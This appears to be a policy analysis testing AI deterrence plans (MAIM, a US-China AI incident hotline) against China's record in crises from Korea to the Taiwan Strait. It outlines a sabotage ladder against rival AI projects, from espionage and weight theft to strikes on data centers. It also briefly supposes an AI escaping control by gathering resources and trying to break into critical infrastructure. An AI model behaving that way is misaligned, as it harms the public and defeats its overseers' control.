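# China's Crisis Behavior as a Test of AI Deterrence Plans

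## What do AI deterrence plans assume about Beijing in a crisis?

AI deterrence plans aim to keep rival states, above all the United States and China, from building advanced AI in ways that threaten one another's survival. In the best-known plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each power expects its rivals to sabotage any AI project that endangers them. A second, milder group of proposals would have Washington and Beijing warn each other about serious AI accidents over an emergency channel, so that neither mistakes a malfunction for an attack.

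Both kinds of plan draw heavily on the Cold War, and so on how American and Soviet leaders handled each other. China has its own habits of warning, retaliating and negotiating, and a record of crises with the United States that goes back to the Korean War. Whether the plans would work depends in part on whether Chinese leaders behave under pressure as the plans assume. The plans seldom list these assumptions in one place.

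### Basic terms

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by threatening to harm it if it does. For example, a nuclear power warns that it will answer a nuclear attack on its cities with one of its own. Compellence uses a threat or limited force to make a rival do something, or stop what it is already doing. A standard example is the US naval blockade of Cuba in 1962, which the Kennedy administration used to press the Soviet Union to remove its missiles from the island. Strategists generally consider compellence harder because the target has to reverse course visibly.

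A signal is a statement or action meant to tell a rival what a state intends or will not accept, such as sending an aircraft carrier toward disputed waters. A red line is an act that a state says or implies will trigger a serious response, as when an alliance declares that an attack on one member is an attack on all. An escalation ladder is a series of increasingly severe steps, such as a protest note, sanctions, a blockade, and then air strikes.

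Red lines can be vague and still deter. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that American generals have suggested they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. No rival seems eager to test where that threshold lies.

### The argument for MAIM

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper starts from what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. That state could subdue its rivals without touching their nuclear weapons, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. It could even neutralize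 their nuclear deterrents, by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by building an impenetrable missile defense. The paper calls this a "strategic monopoly".

The paper uses the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that AI systems carry out entirely on their own. Suppose one AI does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a human, and its owner makes 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year, and a lead of a few months could become too large for any rival to close. Rivals would be in danger whether the leading state lost control of its AI, which would put everyone at risk, or kept control and gained power over them. Promises of good behavior would do little to reassure them. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use.

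Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, raise a similar worry, drawing on the study of international relations, where fear of being overtaken is an old explanation for war. They note that AI capability is harder to measure than the number of planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same project and disagree about who is ahead. They are less sure that a lead would be decisive, and cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But even an unfounded fear can make a government quicker to attack. They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which leaves open how far its leaders share the fear that MAIM relies on.

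The next step is that sabotage is easy and protection is expensive. Advanced AI training needs very large data centers, which missiles can reach. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying one would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders or hackers could still get in. To spy on most AI companies, by their account, an intelligence service needs little more than one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Their example of an escalation ladder runs from there to open conflict:

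| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading AI developers' workplace messages, breaking into staff devices, spying on facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), quietly degrading a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Visible cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical strikes | Attacks on data centers or the power plants that feed them |
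| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers at once, threats against targets unrelated to AI |

The covert step resembles Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. The authors think physical strikes are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks can be enough.

They conclude that a government that expects all this will hold back even without a treaty. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disables a rival's project before it succeeds. In the terms above, the threat is deterrence while the rival project is only a plan, and becomes compellence once training has begun.

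Hendrycks and colleagues believe such a standoff already exists by default, but they do not expect it to stay peaceful on its own, and most of their practical advice is about keeping it peaceful. They say powers should clarify the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a war. Powers should also stop chip smuggling to rogue regimes and improve their cyber tools, so that no leader feels pressure to use missiles. Data centers should be built far from cities. Governments should agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses against nuclear attack, and should let rivals inspect them. The inspectors might be AI systems that check code on site and report only whether the facility is building a dangerous new model. Inspection would also spare data centers that only run consumer services from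 attack. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary, giving way to slow development of superintelligence under joint supervision.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is more wary of the same standoff and sets stricter conditions for it. Rivals must be able to monitor whatever the red line forbids, and to detect and stop a violation before the violator finishes. Responses should not jump from mild to drastic, and both sides need a clear way to de-escalate.

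*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney) gives the most useful version of AI deterrence for testing against Chinese behavior. It reduces the idea to three claims: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, China will sabotage American projects to prevent that, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Critics dispute all three. Delaney adds that the same logic holds with the countries swapped, so Beijing could be either the state that threatens or the one that has to back down.

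### The emergency channel

Plans of the second kind make no threats. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, modeled the proposed hotline on two US–Soviet agreements: the 1963 hotline, which followed the Cuban missile crisis, and a 1971 agreement on communicating about nuclear weapons accidents. Ruhl gives two cases in which such a line might matter. In one, an American autonomous system loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) that the system's next actions are unintended. In the other, China learns that a civilian AI trained in a third country is accumulating resources on the stock markets and trying to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure. The two governments may then have only minutes to act together. Ruhl also proposes that they announce major training runs and new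 AI-enabled military systems in advance.

After the leaders' May 2026 summit in Beijing, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh developed the idea in more detail in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes a model's gradual decline. Their channel would be voluntary, carry only technical facts, and be run by civilian agencies, which they expect to be less exposed to political shocks than the military. Officials would use it routinely so that it would still work in a crisis. It would cover dangers the two countries share, such as theft of a model by a third party or loss of control over an AI. Attacks that one government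 blames on the other would be handled through other channels. They want a separate channel partly because a call on the Defense Telephone Link, the line between the two defense ministries, takes 48 hours' notice to set up.

Other versions differ mainly in ambition. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposes a standing dialogue in which the two countries would write shared definitions, exchange information routinely, establish notification procedures and review incidents afterward. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes only regular exchanges between technical experts, perhaps with a commitment to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happens. MacCarthy and Schonander think it premature to attempt the "crisis management mechanism" that the industry analyst Paul Triolo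 has in mind, which would include agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an AI incident channel (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press).

All these versions assume that each side fears an AI accident enough to want the other's help. Elmgren and Koh regard this shared fear as the best protection against Beijing demanding concessions in return for taking part. There is some evidence that Beijing does have this fear. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a speech that year in which President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems and warned that AI could escape human control.

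### Six assumptions

Together, the proposals make six assumptions about Beijing. MAIM depends on all of them except 5, and would work better if 5 were also true. The emergency channel depends on 2, 4 and 5.

1. Beijing states its red lines clearly. If China is the one threatening sabotage, American officials have to know roughly which project would set it off. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion as the line and accept some ambiguity around it, to be narrowed by talks, though they concede that a threshold as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would deter nobody. An incident channel can do without red lines as long as both governments agree on what an incident is. Triolo's version could not.

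2. Beijing reads American signals as Washington means them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that where talk has failed, an early act of sabotage can itself tell a rival that it has crossed a line. Chinese leaders would then have to see an intrusion into one data center as a limited warning about one project. Over a channel, they would have to believe an American message that a drone is malfunctioning. Washington has not made the reading easy: *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a national AI deterrence strategy as something the United States still lacks, and recommends that its public version be deliberately less specific than the classified one. Even over Taiwan, where both sides have had decades of practice, the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* counts misread military signals among the things that make escalation likely.

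3. Beijing carries out its threats but limits them. Threats it never acts on would restrain nobody, and a response far beyond the provocation could start the war that MAIM is supposed to avert. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. The same essay's list of possible Chinese actions ends with nuclear detonations high above the United States to destroy electronics, so a good deal hangs on the word "limits". The channel does not need this assumption.

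4. Beijing can tell an accident from an attack. This is the confusion that the channel exists to clear up, yet a government has to form some view of an event before it knows whether the channel covers it. Under MAIM the difficulty is worse, because covert sabotage works by looking like bad luck. Chinese engineers who put a ruined training run down to a bug will miss the warning, and engineers who blame Washington for a real bug may prompt their leaders to answer an attack that never took place. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever is behind it. That is a fair point about the decision to start a project. It does not settle what Chinese leaders would do on the morning after a failure.

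5. Beijing talks quickly when asked. A voluntary channel has nothing else to rest on, and in Ruhl's second case a reply that takes a day is worthless. MAIM could in principle run on espionage and sabotage alone. But Hendrycks and Khoja count continuing communication among the tools of deterrence, and a gradual ladder buys time for negotiation only if somebody on the other side is negotiating.

6. Beijing backs down when offered a way out. If the United States threatens a Chinese project, Chinese leaders have to prefer a slowdown with inspections to pressing on. If China is the saboteur, they have to stop once Washington agrees to slow down. An article in War on the Rocks that draws on historical studies, crisis dialogues and simulations gives some reason for doubt, about both capitals: it finds features of each system that could produce enough inflexibility to block a way out. A channel that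 carries only information asks nobody to yield.

### Who decides in Beijing

Each of these assumptions is about a handful of people. The Communist Party controls both the government and the armed forces, so party posts are the ones that matter in a crisis. Xi is general secretary of the party, president of the country and chairman of the Central Military Commission, through which the party commands the PLA. In a 2012 essay for the *China Leadership Monitor*, Swaine listed the holder of those three offices first among the main participants in Chinese crisis decisions, followed by at least some members of the Politburo Standing Committee, possibly working in informal subgroups. Outsiders know very little about how such groups reach a decision.

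The Standing Committee is the inner circle of the Politburo, the party's leading body. According to Chatham House, its seven members decide matters of vital importance, often after seeking advice from ministries. Sun (2022) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that the general secretary handles regular foreign and security business with the help of a top foreign affairs adviser and a top national security adviser. He takes larger questions to the Standing Committee, the full Politburo or the still larger Central Committee. The Quincy Institute lists the high degree of centralization under Xi among the Chinese system's weaknesses in a crisis.

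The removal of Generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in August 2026 left the Central Military Commission with two active members, down from seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The two are Xi and Gen. Zhang Shengmin, whose work includes overseeing military discipline and who joined the Politburo in October, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

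The foreign ministry speaks for China in public, deals with foreign diplomats, and advises on major questions but does not decide them. It also has little AI expertise, so Elmgren and Koh would pair it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, and let notices reach technical staff without first going through the political hierarchy. That might convey the facts quickly, but an order to halt an AI project or call off a retaliation would still have to come from Xi and the few people around him.

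## Do China's warnings predict when it will use force?

China gave warnings before it entered the Korean War in 1950, attacked India in 1962 and invaded Vietnam in 1979. It has also used much of the same language in disputes where it did not attack. This record supports the assumption that Beijing announces what it will not accept, at least when it sees a large threat. It gives less support to the assumption that outsiders can tell in time which warnings to believe, and the evidence is mixed on whether Beijing keeps its response limited.

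### Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force to defend the South. By late September, after a landing at Inchon, that force was driving the North Koreans back toward the 38th parallel, the prewar boundary. Chinese leaders did not want American troops on their border. Beijing and Washington had no diplomatic relations, so China had to send its warnings through the press or other governments.

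The earliest warnings reached American diplomats thirdhand. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram of September 29, 1950, Alan Kirk passed on what a British colleague had learned from the Indians. K.M. Panikkar, India's ambassador in Beijing, had reported that Chinese leaders favored intervening if UN forces crossed the 38th parallel, and that they believed Washington meant to carry the war into China and restore Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader they had driven to Taiwan. A Dutch diplomat in Beijing had sent home a similar report. Kirk doubted both. He argued that the logical time for China to intervene had been when UN troops were desperately holding a small area around Pusan, and that Beijing was now probably bluffing, but he still advised prudence.

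Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, then made the threat in public. In a speech for the first anniversary of the People's Republic, he said China would not stand idle "should imperialism wantonly invade the territory of its neighbour". Hong Kong's China Mail reported the speech on October 2 in *China Not to Allow Invasion of Neighbour* (1950), next to the news that South Korean troops had crossed the parallel.

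On October 3 Zhou gave Panikkar a message for the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. The Chinese text is in the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950). Zhou said that China could not sit by if American troops crossed the parallel. It would *guan*, which means roughly "take charge of it" or "concern ourselves with it". He also called for an immediate end to the fighting and the withdrawal of foreign troops. Panikkar pointed out that the Americans might cross within 12 hours, while the Indian government would need 18 to do anything useful. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

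Panikkar sent his report to Delhi, and the US embassy in London sent the warning to Washington the same day. In Delhi, a senior Indian official named Bajpai read parts of Panikkar's telegrams aloud to the American ambassador, Henderson. Henderson (1950) reports in *The Ambassador in India (Henderson) to the Secretary of State* that the meeting soured when he made a remark that Bajpai took as a slight on Nehru.

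The threat became more explicit on its way to Washington. On October 5, *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Webb, 1950) told American embassies that China would send troops into North Korea if US forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. The published Chinese transcript contains neither the promise of troops nor the exemption for South Koreans. Zhou may have said more to Panikkar than Beijing later printed. Either way, Washington had been told which line US forces must not cross and what China would do if they did, so it is hard to blame what followed on vague wording.

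American officials understood the threat but did not believe it. At President Truman's request, the CIA prepared a set of estimates, *Critical Situations in the Far East*, with which the intelligence staffs of the State Department, Army, Navy and Air Force concurred. The analysts acknowledged Zhou's statements and the troop movements in Manchuria, but saw "no convincing indications" that China intended to intervene on a full scale (reprinted in Teaching American History, 1950). They thought intervention "not probable in 1950" unless Moscow chose global war. Like Kirk, they reasoned that the best military moment had passed, but Zhou's warning was about where American troops must not go, not when China could most easily win. Panikkar's role in relaying the warning probably made it less credible, since the Indian History Collective's *Panikkar's 1950 Ordeal* portrays him as a go-between working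 amid considerable diplomatic distrust.

Chinese leaders were still arguing over whether to enter the war, which was a better reason to doubt the warning, though the analysts did not know it. Ten days after the meeting with Panikkar, with American troops already north of the parallel, Mao reported in *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai* (1950) that he and other Politburo members had agreed to send troops even without Soviet air support. Perfect intelligence in early October would have shown the Americans that China had not fully decided to carry out its threat.

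Chinese troops secretly crossed the Yalu River into Korea on October 19. On October 28 the CIA (1950) still considered reports of independent, organized Chinese units there unconfirmed. Three days later American commanders knew of elements from five Chinese divisions. According to the official history on Korean War Online (1950), General J. Lawton Collins, the Army chief of staff, suggested that China might be trying to save face, since Zhou had publicly promised not to stand idly by. Zhou's threat thus became a reason to take the first evidence that China was acting on it less seriously. The Chinese then pushed the UN force back to the 38th parallel, and the war lasted until July 1953.

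Officials took Zhou's warnings a little more seriously afterward. In February 1951, British officials wondered whether a new warning, apparently about Indochina, was only propaganda. But Penfield (1951), reporting from the US embassy in London, noted their underlying worry that Zhou "may really mean what he says".

Historians disagree about whether stopping at the parallel would have kept China out. In the classic study *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960), Allen Whiting argued that Mao was protecting China's security. He Kai, in *China's Foreign Policy Crises after the Cold War* (2016), contrasts this view with 1990s work by Chen Jian and Shuguang Zhang, who used newer Chinese documents and gave more weight to Mao's revolutionary nationalism. Zhou's warning was a genuine offer if Whiting was right, but Chen and Zhang's account implies that a halt might have done less to keep China out.

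The closest parallel to the 1950 Korean crisis came in Vietnam. *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises*, by a Chinese security analyst, describes the messages that Chinese leaders sent Washington through several channels in the first half of 1965. They said China would not start a war with the United States or send troops to South Vietnam, but warned that American ground forces must not cross the 17th parallel into the North. If the Americans kept to air and naval attacks there, Chinese forces would only provide combat support. The United States never invaded the North, but it had other reasons to hold back, so this does not prove that deterrence worked. Still, the messages were better than those of 1950 because they specified what China would and would not do at each level of American action.

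### India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979

China built up its warnings over months before both of these wars. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013) reconstructs the sequences day by day from official statements and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

The 1962 war with India grew out of a border dispute in the Himalayas. China had built a road across land that India claimed, and in 1961 India began moving army posts forward into the disputed zone. The Chinese foreign ministry protested in August 1961. In November it told Delhi not to mistake restraint for weakness, and by April 1962 it was saying that Indian posts on Chinese territory would compel its guards to defend themselves. It also repeatedly asked for talks, and on October 3 it was still proposing that they begin on October 15. China attacked on October 20. In November it declared a unilateral ceasefire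 and withdrew to its side of the line the two armies had held before the war. Godwin and Miller think China's deeper concern was its control of Tibet, which the road supplied.

China's warnings to Vietnam began in July 1978, when local officials protested border incidents, and escalated through vice ministers, the foreign ministry and senior leaders. On February 17, 1979, the government declared that its troops had to counterattack, and the invasion started that day. The same statement said that China did not want "an inch" of Vietnamese territory and would reopen negotiations if Hanoi stopped its provocations. The fighting ended in March.

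Nearly all the border warnings concerned Vietnamese incursions, but Beijing objected more to Vietnam's power in Indochina and its alliance with Moscow. The two sharpest changes in the warnings' tone came just after Vietnam signed a security treaty with the Soviet Union in November 1978 and on the day in December when it launched a full-scale invasion of Cambodia, China's ally. If Vietnam had quieted the border but still invaded Cambodia, China might well have attacked anyway. The warnings were therefore useful for predicting when war would come, but they gave Hanoi little guidance on how to avoid it.

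The Chinese scholars Wang Jisi and Xu Hui, whose work Godwin and Miller summarize, trace the limits in both wars to the 1930s and 1940s, when the Communists were fighting stronger enemies. Mao's rule then was to fight on just grounds, to one's own advantage and with restraint. Under this rule, China should strike only after an attack and stop once it has repelled the attacker. This explanation fits India and Vietnam reasonably well, but it fits Korea less well, since Chinese troops fought there for nearly three years.

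Andrew Scobell, an American scholar of the Chinese military, is more skeptical of the same tradition. According to He Kai, Scobell sees a "cult of defense" that lets Chinese leaders present offensive operations as self-defense, which makes war more likely. Both views can be partly right, since Beijing called its attacks on India and Vietnam defensive counterattacks but also stopped them.

### The vocabulary of warning

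Whiting, who had studied the warnings over Korea, later examined those over India and Indochina in *The Chinese Calculus of Deterrence*. Godwin and Miller extended this line of research to 2004 and found a rough scale of phrases that recurred from one dispute to the next. India and Vietnam heard them in almost the same order:

| What Beijing said | India | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Do not mistake restraint for weakness | November 2, 1961 | November 7, 1978 |
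| Do not "turn a deaf ear" to China's warnings | July 13, 1962 | November 10, 1978 |
| China's patience has limits | September 22, 1962 | December 13, 1978 |
| You cannot say that we gave no warning | September 22, 1962 | December 25, 1978 |
| We have no choice but to strike back | October 20, 1962 | February 17, 1979 |

China used the phrase about having given warning four weeks before it attacked India and nearly eight weeks before it attacked Vietnam. Godwin and Miller interpret the December 1978 version to mean that Beijing had already decided to fight, but they are judging with hindsight and Hanoi did not have the full record of warnings at the time.

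The speaker's rank also matters, and they consider it more important than the words. A remark at a foreign ministry press briefing carries less weight than a formal ministry statement, which carries less than a statement in the government's name. In the *People's Daily*, an article signed "Commentator" represents the view of the paper and so of the party leadership, but an editorial ranks one step higher. Among officials, the weight increases from provincial chiefs to ministers, Politburo members and finally the party's general secretary. The same warnings not to play with fire or to pull back from the precipice mean little when they come from ordinary columnists.

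Chinese leaders first use these warnings to try to make the other side stop. If that fails, they use the accumulated protests to show audiences at home and abroad that China was patient and had no choice. The scale gives the government being warned only a rough idea of when Beijing has moved from deterring a war to justifying one. That matters because a concession may no longer help by then.

### Strong words without force

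Godwin and Miller identify nine episodes in which Beijing used this system. Four ended in combat that China started: Korea, India, the Soviet border in 1969 and Vietnam in 1979. The other five were the American war in Vietnam and four disputes over Taiwan between 1991 and 2004. China did not attack Taiwan in any of the four disputes, although it fired missiles into nearby waters in 1995–96 and issued its most severe warnings since the Cold War in 1999. During the American war in Vietnam, Chinese anti-aircraft crews fought American planes, but China never fought the ground war it had threatened.

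Force followed in four of the nine episodes that Godwin and Miller studied, but the share for all stern Chinese statements must be much smaller. They chose episodes that they already knew to be serious, and Beijing issues a great many milder protests that lead nowhere. When no attack followed, Beijing was not necessarily bluffing. The other side may have backed down, or may never have meant to do what Beijing feared.

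China's repeated use of similar warnings makes them even harder to interpret. Shortly before China entered the Korean War, Zhou said that it would not stand idle. The Chinese president told Taiwan almost the same thing in 1991, and no war followed. *China's Rage Machine*, a 2026 opinion piece by Yu, describes a week of such language before a presidential visit to Beijing as "almost ritualistic" and a sign of weakness. Kirk and the CIA's analysts similarly discounted China's warnings in 1950, before it entered the Korean War.

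China's silence has been a more useful signal than its warnings. Godwin and Miller found that China had never risked a major war without warning its opponent, with the possible exception of 1969, when about 300 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island. If senior Chinese officials have issued no warning, a large attack is probably not close.

That rule does not cover smaller uses of force. In January 1974 China demanded that South Vietnam remove its troops from the Spratly Islands, then later that month seized the rest of a different group, the Paracels. Godwin and Miller think surprise appeals to Beijing when it can win quickly and the opponent has no strong ally. China has also taken actions short of war in its South China Sea disputes. Zhang (2019) describes the seizure of Mischief Reef in 1995, a ban on Philippine bananas in 2012 and the ramming of Vietnamese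 ships in 2014. Unlike the border wars, these actions did not follow months of editorials.

This matters for MAIM because its first steps are espionage and covert sabotage, which are much more like occupying a reef than sending an army into Vietnam. A government that waited for *People's Daily* editorials before guarding its data centers might be spied on or sabotaged before any appeared.

### What the statistics add

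Three wars are a small sample, so researchers have also studied Chinese behavior across many more disputes. In a 1998 article in *The China Quarterly*, Alastair Iain Johnston used a dataset of militarized interstate disputes, which are cases where one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. In a passage that He Kai quotes, Johnston found that from 1949 to 1992 China got into such disputes more often than most major powers, though not more often than the United States. Once in a dispute, China also tended to use more violence than the others did.

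The finding helps test the claim that China fights only as a last resort. But the dataset counts confrontations regardless of how they began, and it does not record whether China had warned anyone. It also includes minor incidents. In the first post-Cold War dispute it lists for China, a North Korean patrol boat fired on a Chinese fishing boat.

M. Taylor Fravel's *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008) starts from territorial disputes instead, so it includes those that China settled peacefully, which a list of wars would omit. Fravel found that China had offered compromises in most of its disputes and fought over only a minority, mainly where its leaders thought their hold on a claim was weakening. But governments can divide land or leave a claim to the next generation, and it is not obvious that they could do either with a lead in advanced AI.

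He Kai uses prospect theory to explain when Chinese leaders escalate a crisis and when they back off. Prospect theory is a finding from psychology that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. In He Kai's model, leaders want above all to stay in power, and a severe crisis, weak authority at home and heavy international pressure put them in a position of loss. The model predicts that they will then use military or diplomatic coercion. Under the opposite conditions, it predicts partial or full accommodation.

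The test covers eight crises between 1993 and 2012, of which five were with the United States, two with Japan and one with the Philippines. He Kai works out what the model predicts for each crisis and compares it with what China did. China's responses ranged from letting inspectors search the *Yinhe* in 1993, a Chinese cargo ship that Washington suspected of carrying chemical weapons materials, to conducting the missile tests near Taiwan.

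Even when the model predicts the outcome correctly, leaders may not have reasoned as it describes, and He Kai presents it as one explanation among several. The researcher also has to judge from speeches, memoirs and interviews how secure a leader felt. None of the eight crises led to war, so they cannot show when China would start one.

The model gives conflicting predictions for AI. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to build superintelligence, they would face a severe crisis under heavy outside pressure, which makes risk-taking more likely, but Xi's strong position within the party makes caution more likely. Delaney's argument that China would sabotage American projects rather than lose its power is based on the country's losses, while He Kai's model is based on whether the leader expects to survive politically. A leader could be secure at home and still see the country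 falling behind, and none of the eight cases is similar enough to that situation to support a prediction.

### What made a warning clear

The most explicit warnings in these cases depended on a boundary that both sides knew, a public text, and troops that the other side could see. The Korean case had the first two, and American analysts had noticed the troop movements in Manchuria, although China hid its troops' crossing into Korea. Washington still misread the warning despite this evidence, and a red line about AI would start with less evidence behind it.

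The boundary is the hardest to replace. The 38th parallel was on maps, and newspapers reported within a day or so that troops had crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, which would happen inside a company's computers, probably gradually, as AI systems took over more of the research. Chinese intelligence might learn of it late or disagree with the Americans about whether it had happened.

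Beijing could use the same newspaper and phrases to warn about AI, but it would also have to say which act it forbids, probably in more technical detail than a *People's Daily* editorial usually contains. "China's patience has limits" made sense in 1962 because Delhi knew which posts China wanted gone.

Troops are expensive to move to a border, and they can still fight after the enemy has seen them. But if China reveals a secret way into a data center's network, the defenders can close it. China could display missiles instead, but that would threaten the kind of strike that MAIM is meant to make unnecessary.

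China would also find it harder to show that its attack was limited. In 1962, India could see Chinese soldiers withdraw across the line, but a cyberattack on a data center would involve no visible withdrawal. American officials would have to decide whether to believe that China had left nothing else in their systems.

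## How did the Taiwan Strait crises escalate and end?

Beijing has used or displayed limited force against Taiwan in four crises since 1954. Each time it avoided a fight with American forces, and each crisis ended without either government admitting defeat. This record is some of the best evidence for two of the assumptions behind AI deterrence, that China keeps its responses limited and that it accepts a way out of a crisis. But Beijing mostly designed those ways out itself and never had to give up anything important. Since 2022, its forces have also continued much of the activity they began during a crisis.

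### The offshore islands, 1954–55

After losing the civil war and moving to Taiwan in 1949, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government kept garrisons on small islands close to the mainland and raided the coast from them. On September 3, 1954, Chinese artillery shelled Kinmen, then usually called Quemoy, and killed two American officers stationed there.

According to *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises*, Beijing wanted to capture the islands off Zhejiang province, stop the raids and prevent Washington from signing a defense treaty with Chiang. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* calls the shelling a misguided attempt to prevent the treaty, which Washington signed in December. The treaty named Taiwan and the nearby Penghu islands but left it unclear whether the United States would defend Kinmen.

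In January 1955 Chinese troops captured Yijiangshan, a small island off Zhejiang. Congress then authorized President Eisenhower to use force to defend Taiwan, and the US Navy helped the Nationalists evacuate the neighboring Dachen islands. In March Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against strictly military targets, as one would use a bullet. The Quincy Institute argues that Mao's aims were more political than military and that American officials did not fully see how cautious he was. It also says the nuclear threats almost certainly sped up China's work on its own bomb.

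The crisis began to ease on April 23, when Zhou Enlai announced at a conference of Asian and African governments in Bandung, Indonesia, that China did not want a war with the United States and would negotiate to reduce tension around Taiwan. Three days later Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said the United States was willing to discuss a ceasefire. The fighting died down, and American and Chinese ambassadors began meeting in Geneva on August 1, at about the time China released 11 captured American airmen.

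Zhou conceded little in his offer. He did not give up the claim to Taiwan or promise to leave Kinmen alone, and China already held the Zhejiang islands. The ambassadors soon agreed that each country would let the other's civilians go home, but they settled almost nothing else, although they had met 136 times by 1970. Still, the meetings gave the two governments a regular place to talk, which they had lacked during the Korean War.

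### Shelling on odd days, 1958

On August 23, 1958, China began shelling Kinmen again. It fired tens of thousands of shells on the first day and nearly half a million within six weeks, mostly to cut off the garrison's supplies. *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises* lists Beijing's aims as responding to new Nationalist raids, seizing the islands off Fujian province if it got the chance, and finding out how much the American treaty covered. The historian Chen Jian adds that Mao had a domestic motive, because tension abroad helped him mobilize people for the Great Leap Forward, the crash industrialization campaign he was starting.

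The United States sent aircraft carriers, hinted again that it might use nuclear weapons, and on September 7 began escorting Nationalist supply ships. The escorts stopped three miles from Kinmen. Mao told his gunners to fire on the Nationalist ships but not the American ones. Washington and Beijing had never negotiated this arrangement, but it let the battle continue for weeks without a war between them.

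On the day before the first escort, Zhou had offered to restart the ambassadorial talks, which had lapsed the previous December. They resumed in Warsaw on September 15 but quickly stalled, because Washington wanted a ceasefire and Beijing wanted American forces to leave. Beijing then wound down the crisis on its own. On October 6 Defense Minister Peng Dehuai announced a one-week pause on condition that the American escorts stop, which they did, and later extended it by two weeks. China resumed shelling on October 20, while Dulles was on his way to Taiwan. Five days later Peng announced that China would not shell Kinmen's landing sites on even-numbered days, so that the garrison could bring in supplies.

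China kept up this alternate-day shelling for about 20 years, eventually with shells full of leaflets, and stopped on January 1, 1979, when the United States recognized the People's Republic. The schedule let Mao insist that the civil war was continuing and that he had accepted no ceasefire, though in practice the danger was over.

*Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises* says that Mao gave up on capturing Kinmen and Matsu, another island group, to frustrate an American attempt to create "two Chinas". Losing its government's last foothold next to the mainland would have made Taiwan easier to treat as a separate country. The motive is plausible, but Mao acted on it only after supply convoys had broken the blockade, and it spared him from explaining a failure. Whatever his motive, he could redefine success without needing anything from Washington.

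### The missile tests of 1995–96

The third crisis began when the Clinton administration reversed its policy and granted Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, a visa to speak at Cornell University, his alma mater, in June 1995. Gunness and Saunders (2022), in *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War*, drew on interviews with 17 American officials and scholars and 12 of their Taiwanese counterparts. They conclude that the visa triggered the crisis but was not its underlying cause, since Beijing saw it as the latest in a series of moves toward independence. China wanted Washington to stop what it considered tacit support for independence, and Taiwan to stop seeking a larger international role. It also hoped to weaken Lee at home. China's demands were a form of compellence because they required both Washington and Taipei to change what they were already doing.

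The political scientist Robert Ross reconstructs the exchanges in *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* (2000). The main steps were:

| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | Fires six ballistic missiles into waters near Taiwan | Says the tests do not contribute to peace and stability |
| August | Holds more missile tests and live-fire exercises | Repeats the statement; privately says visits like Lee's will be rare |
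| November | Practices an island landing and an attack on a mock-up of Taiwan's largest airport | Makes no public comment |
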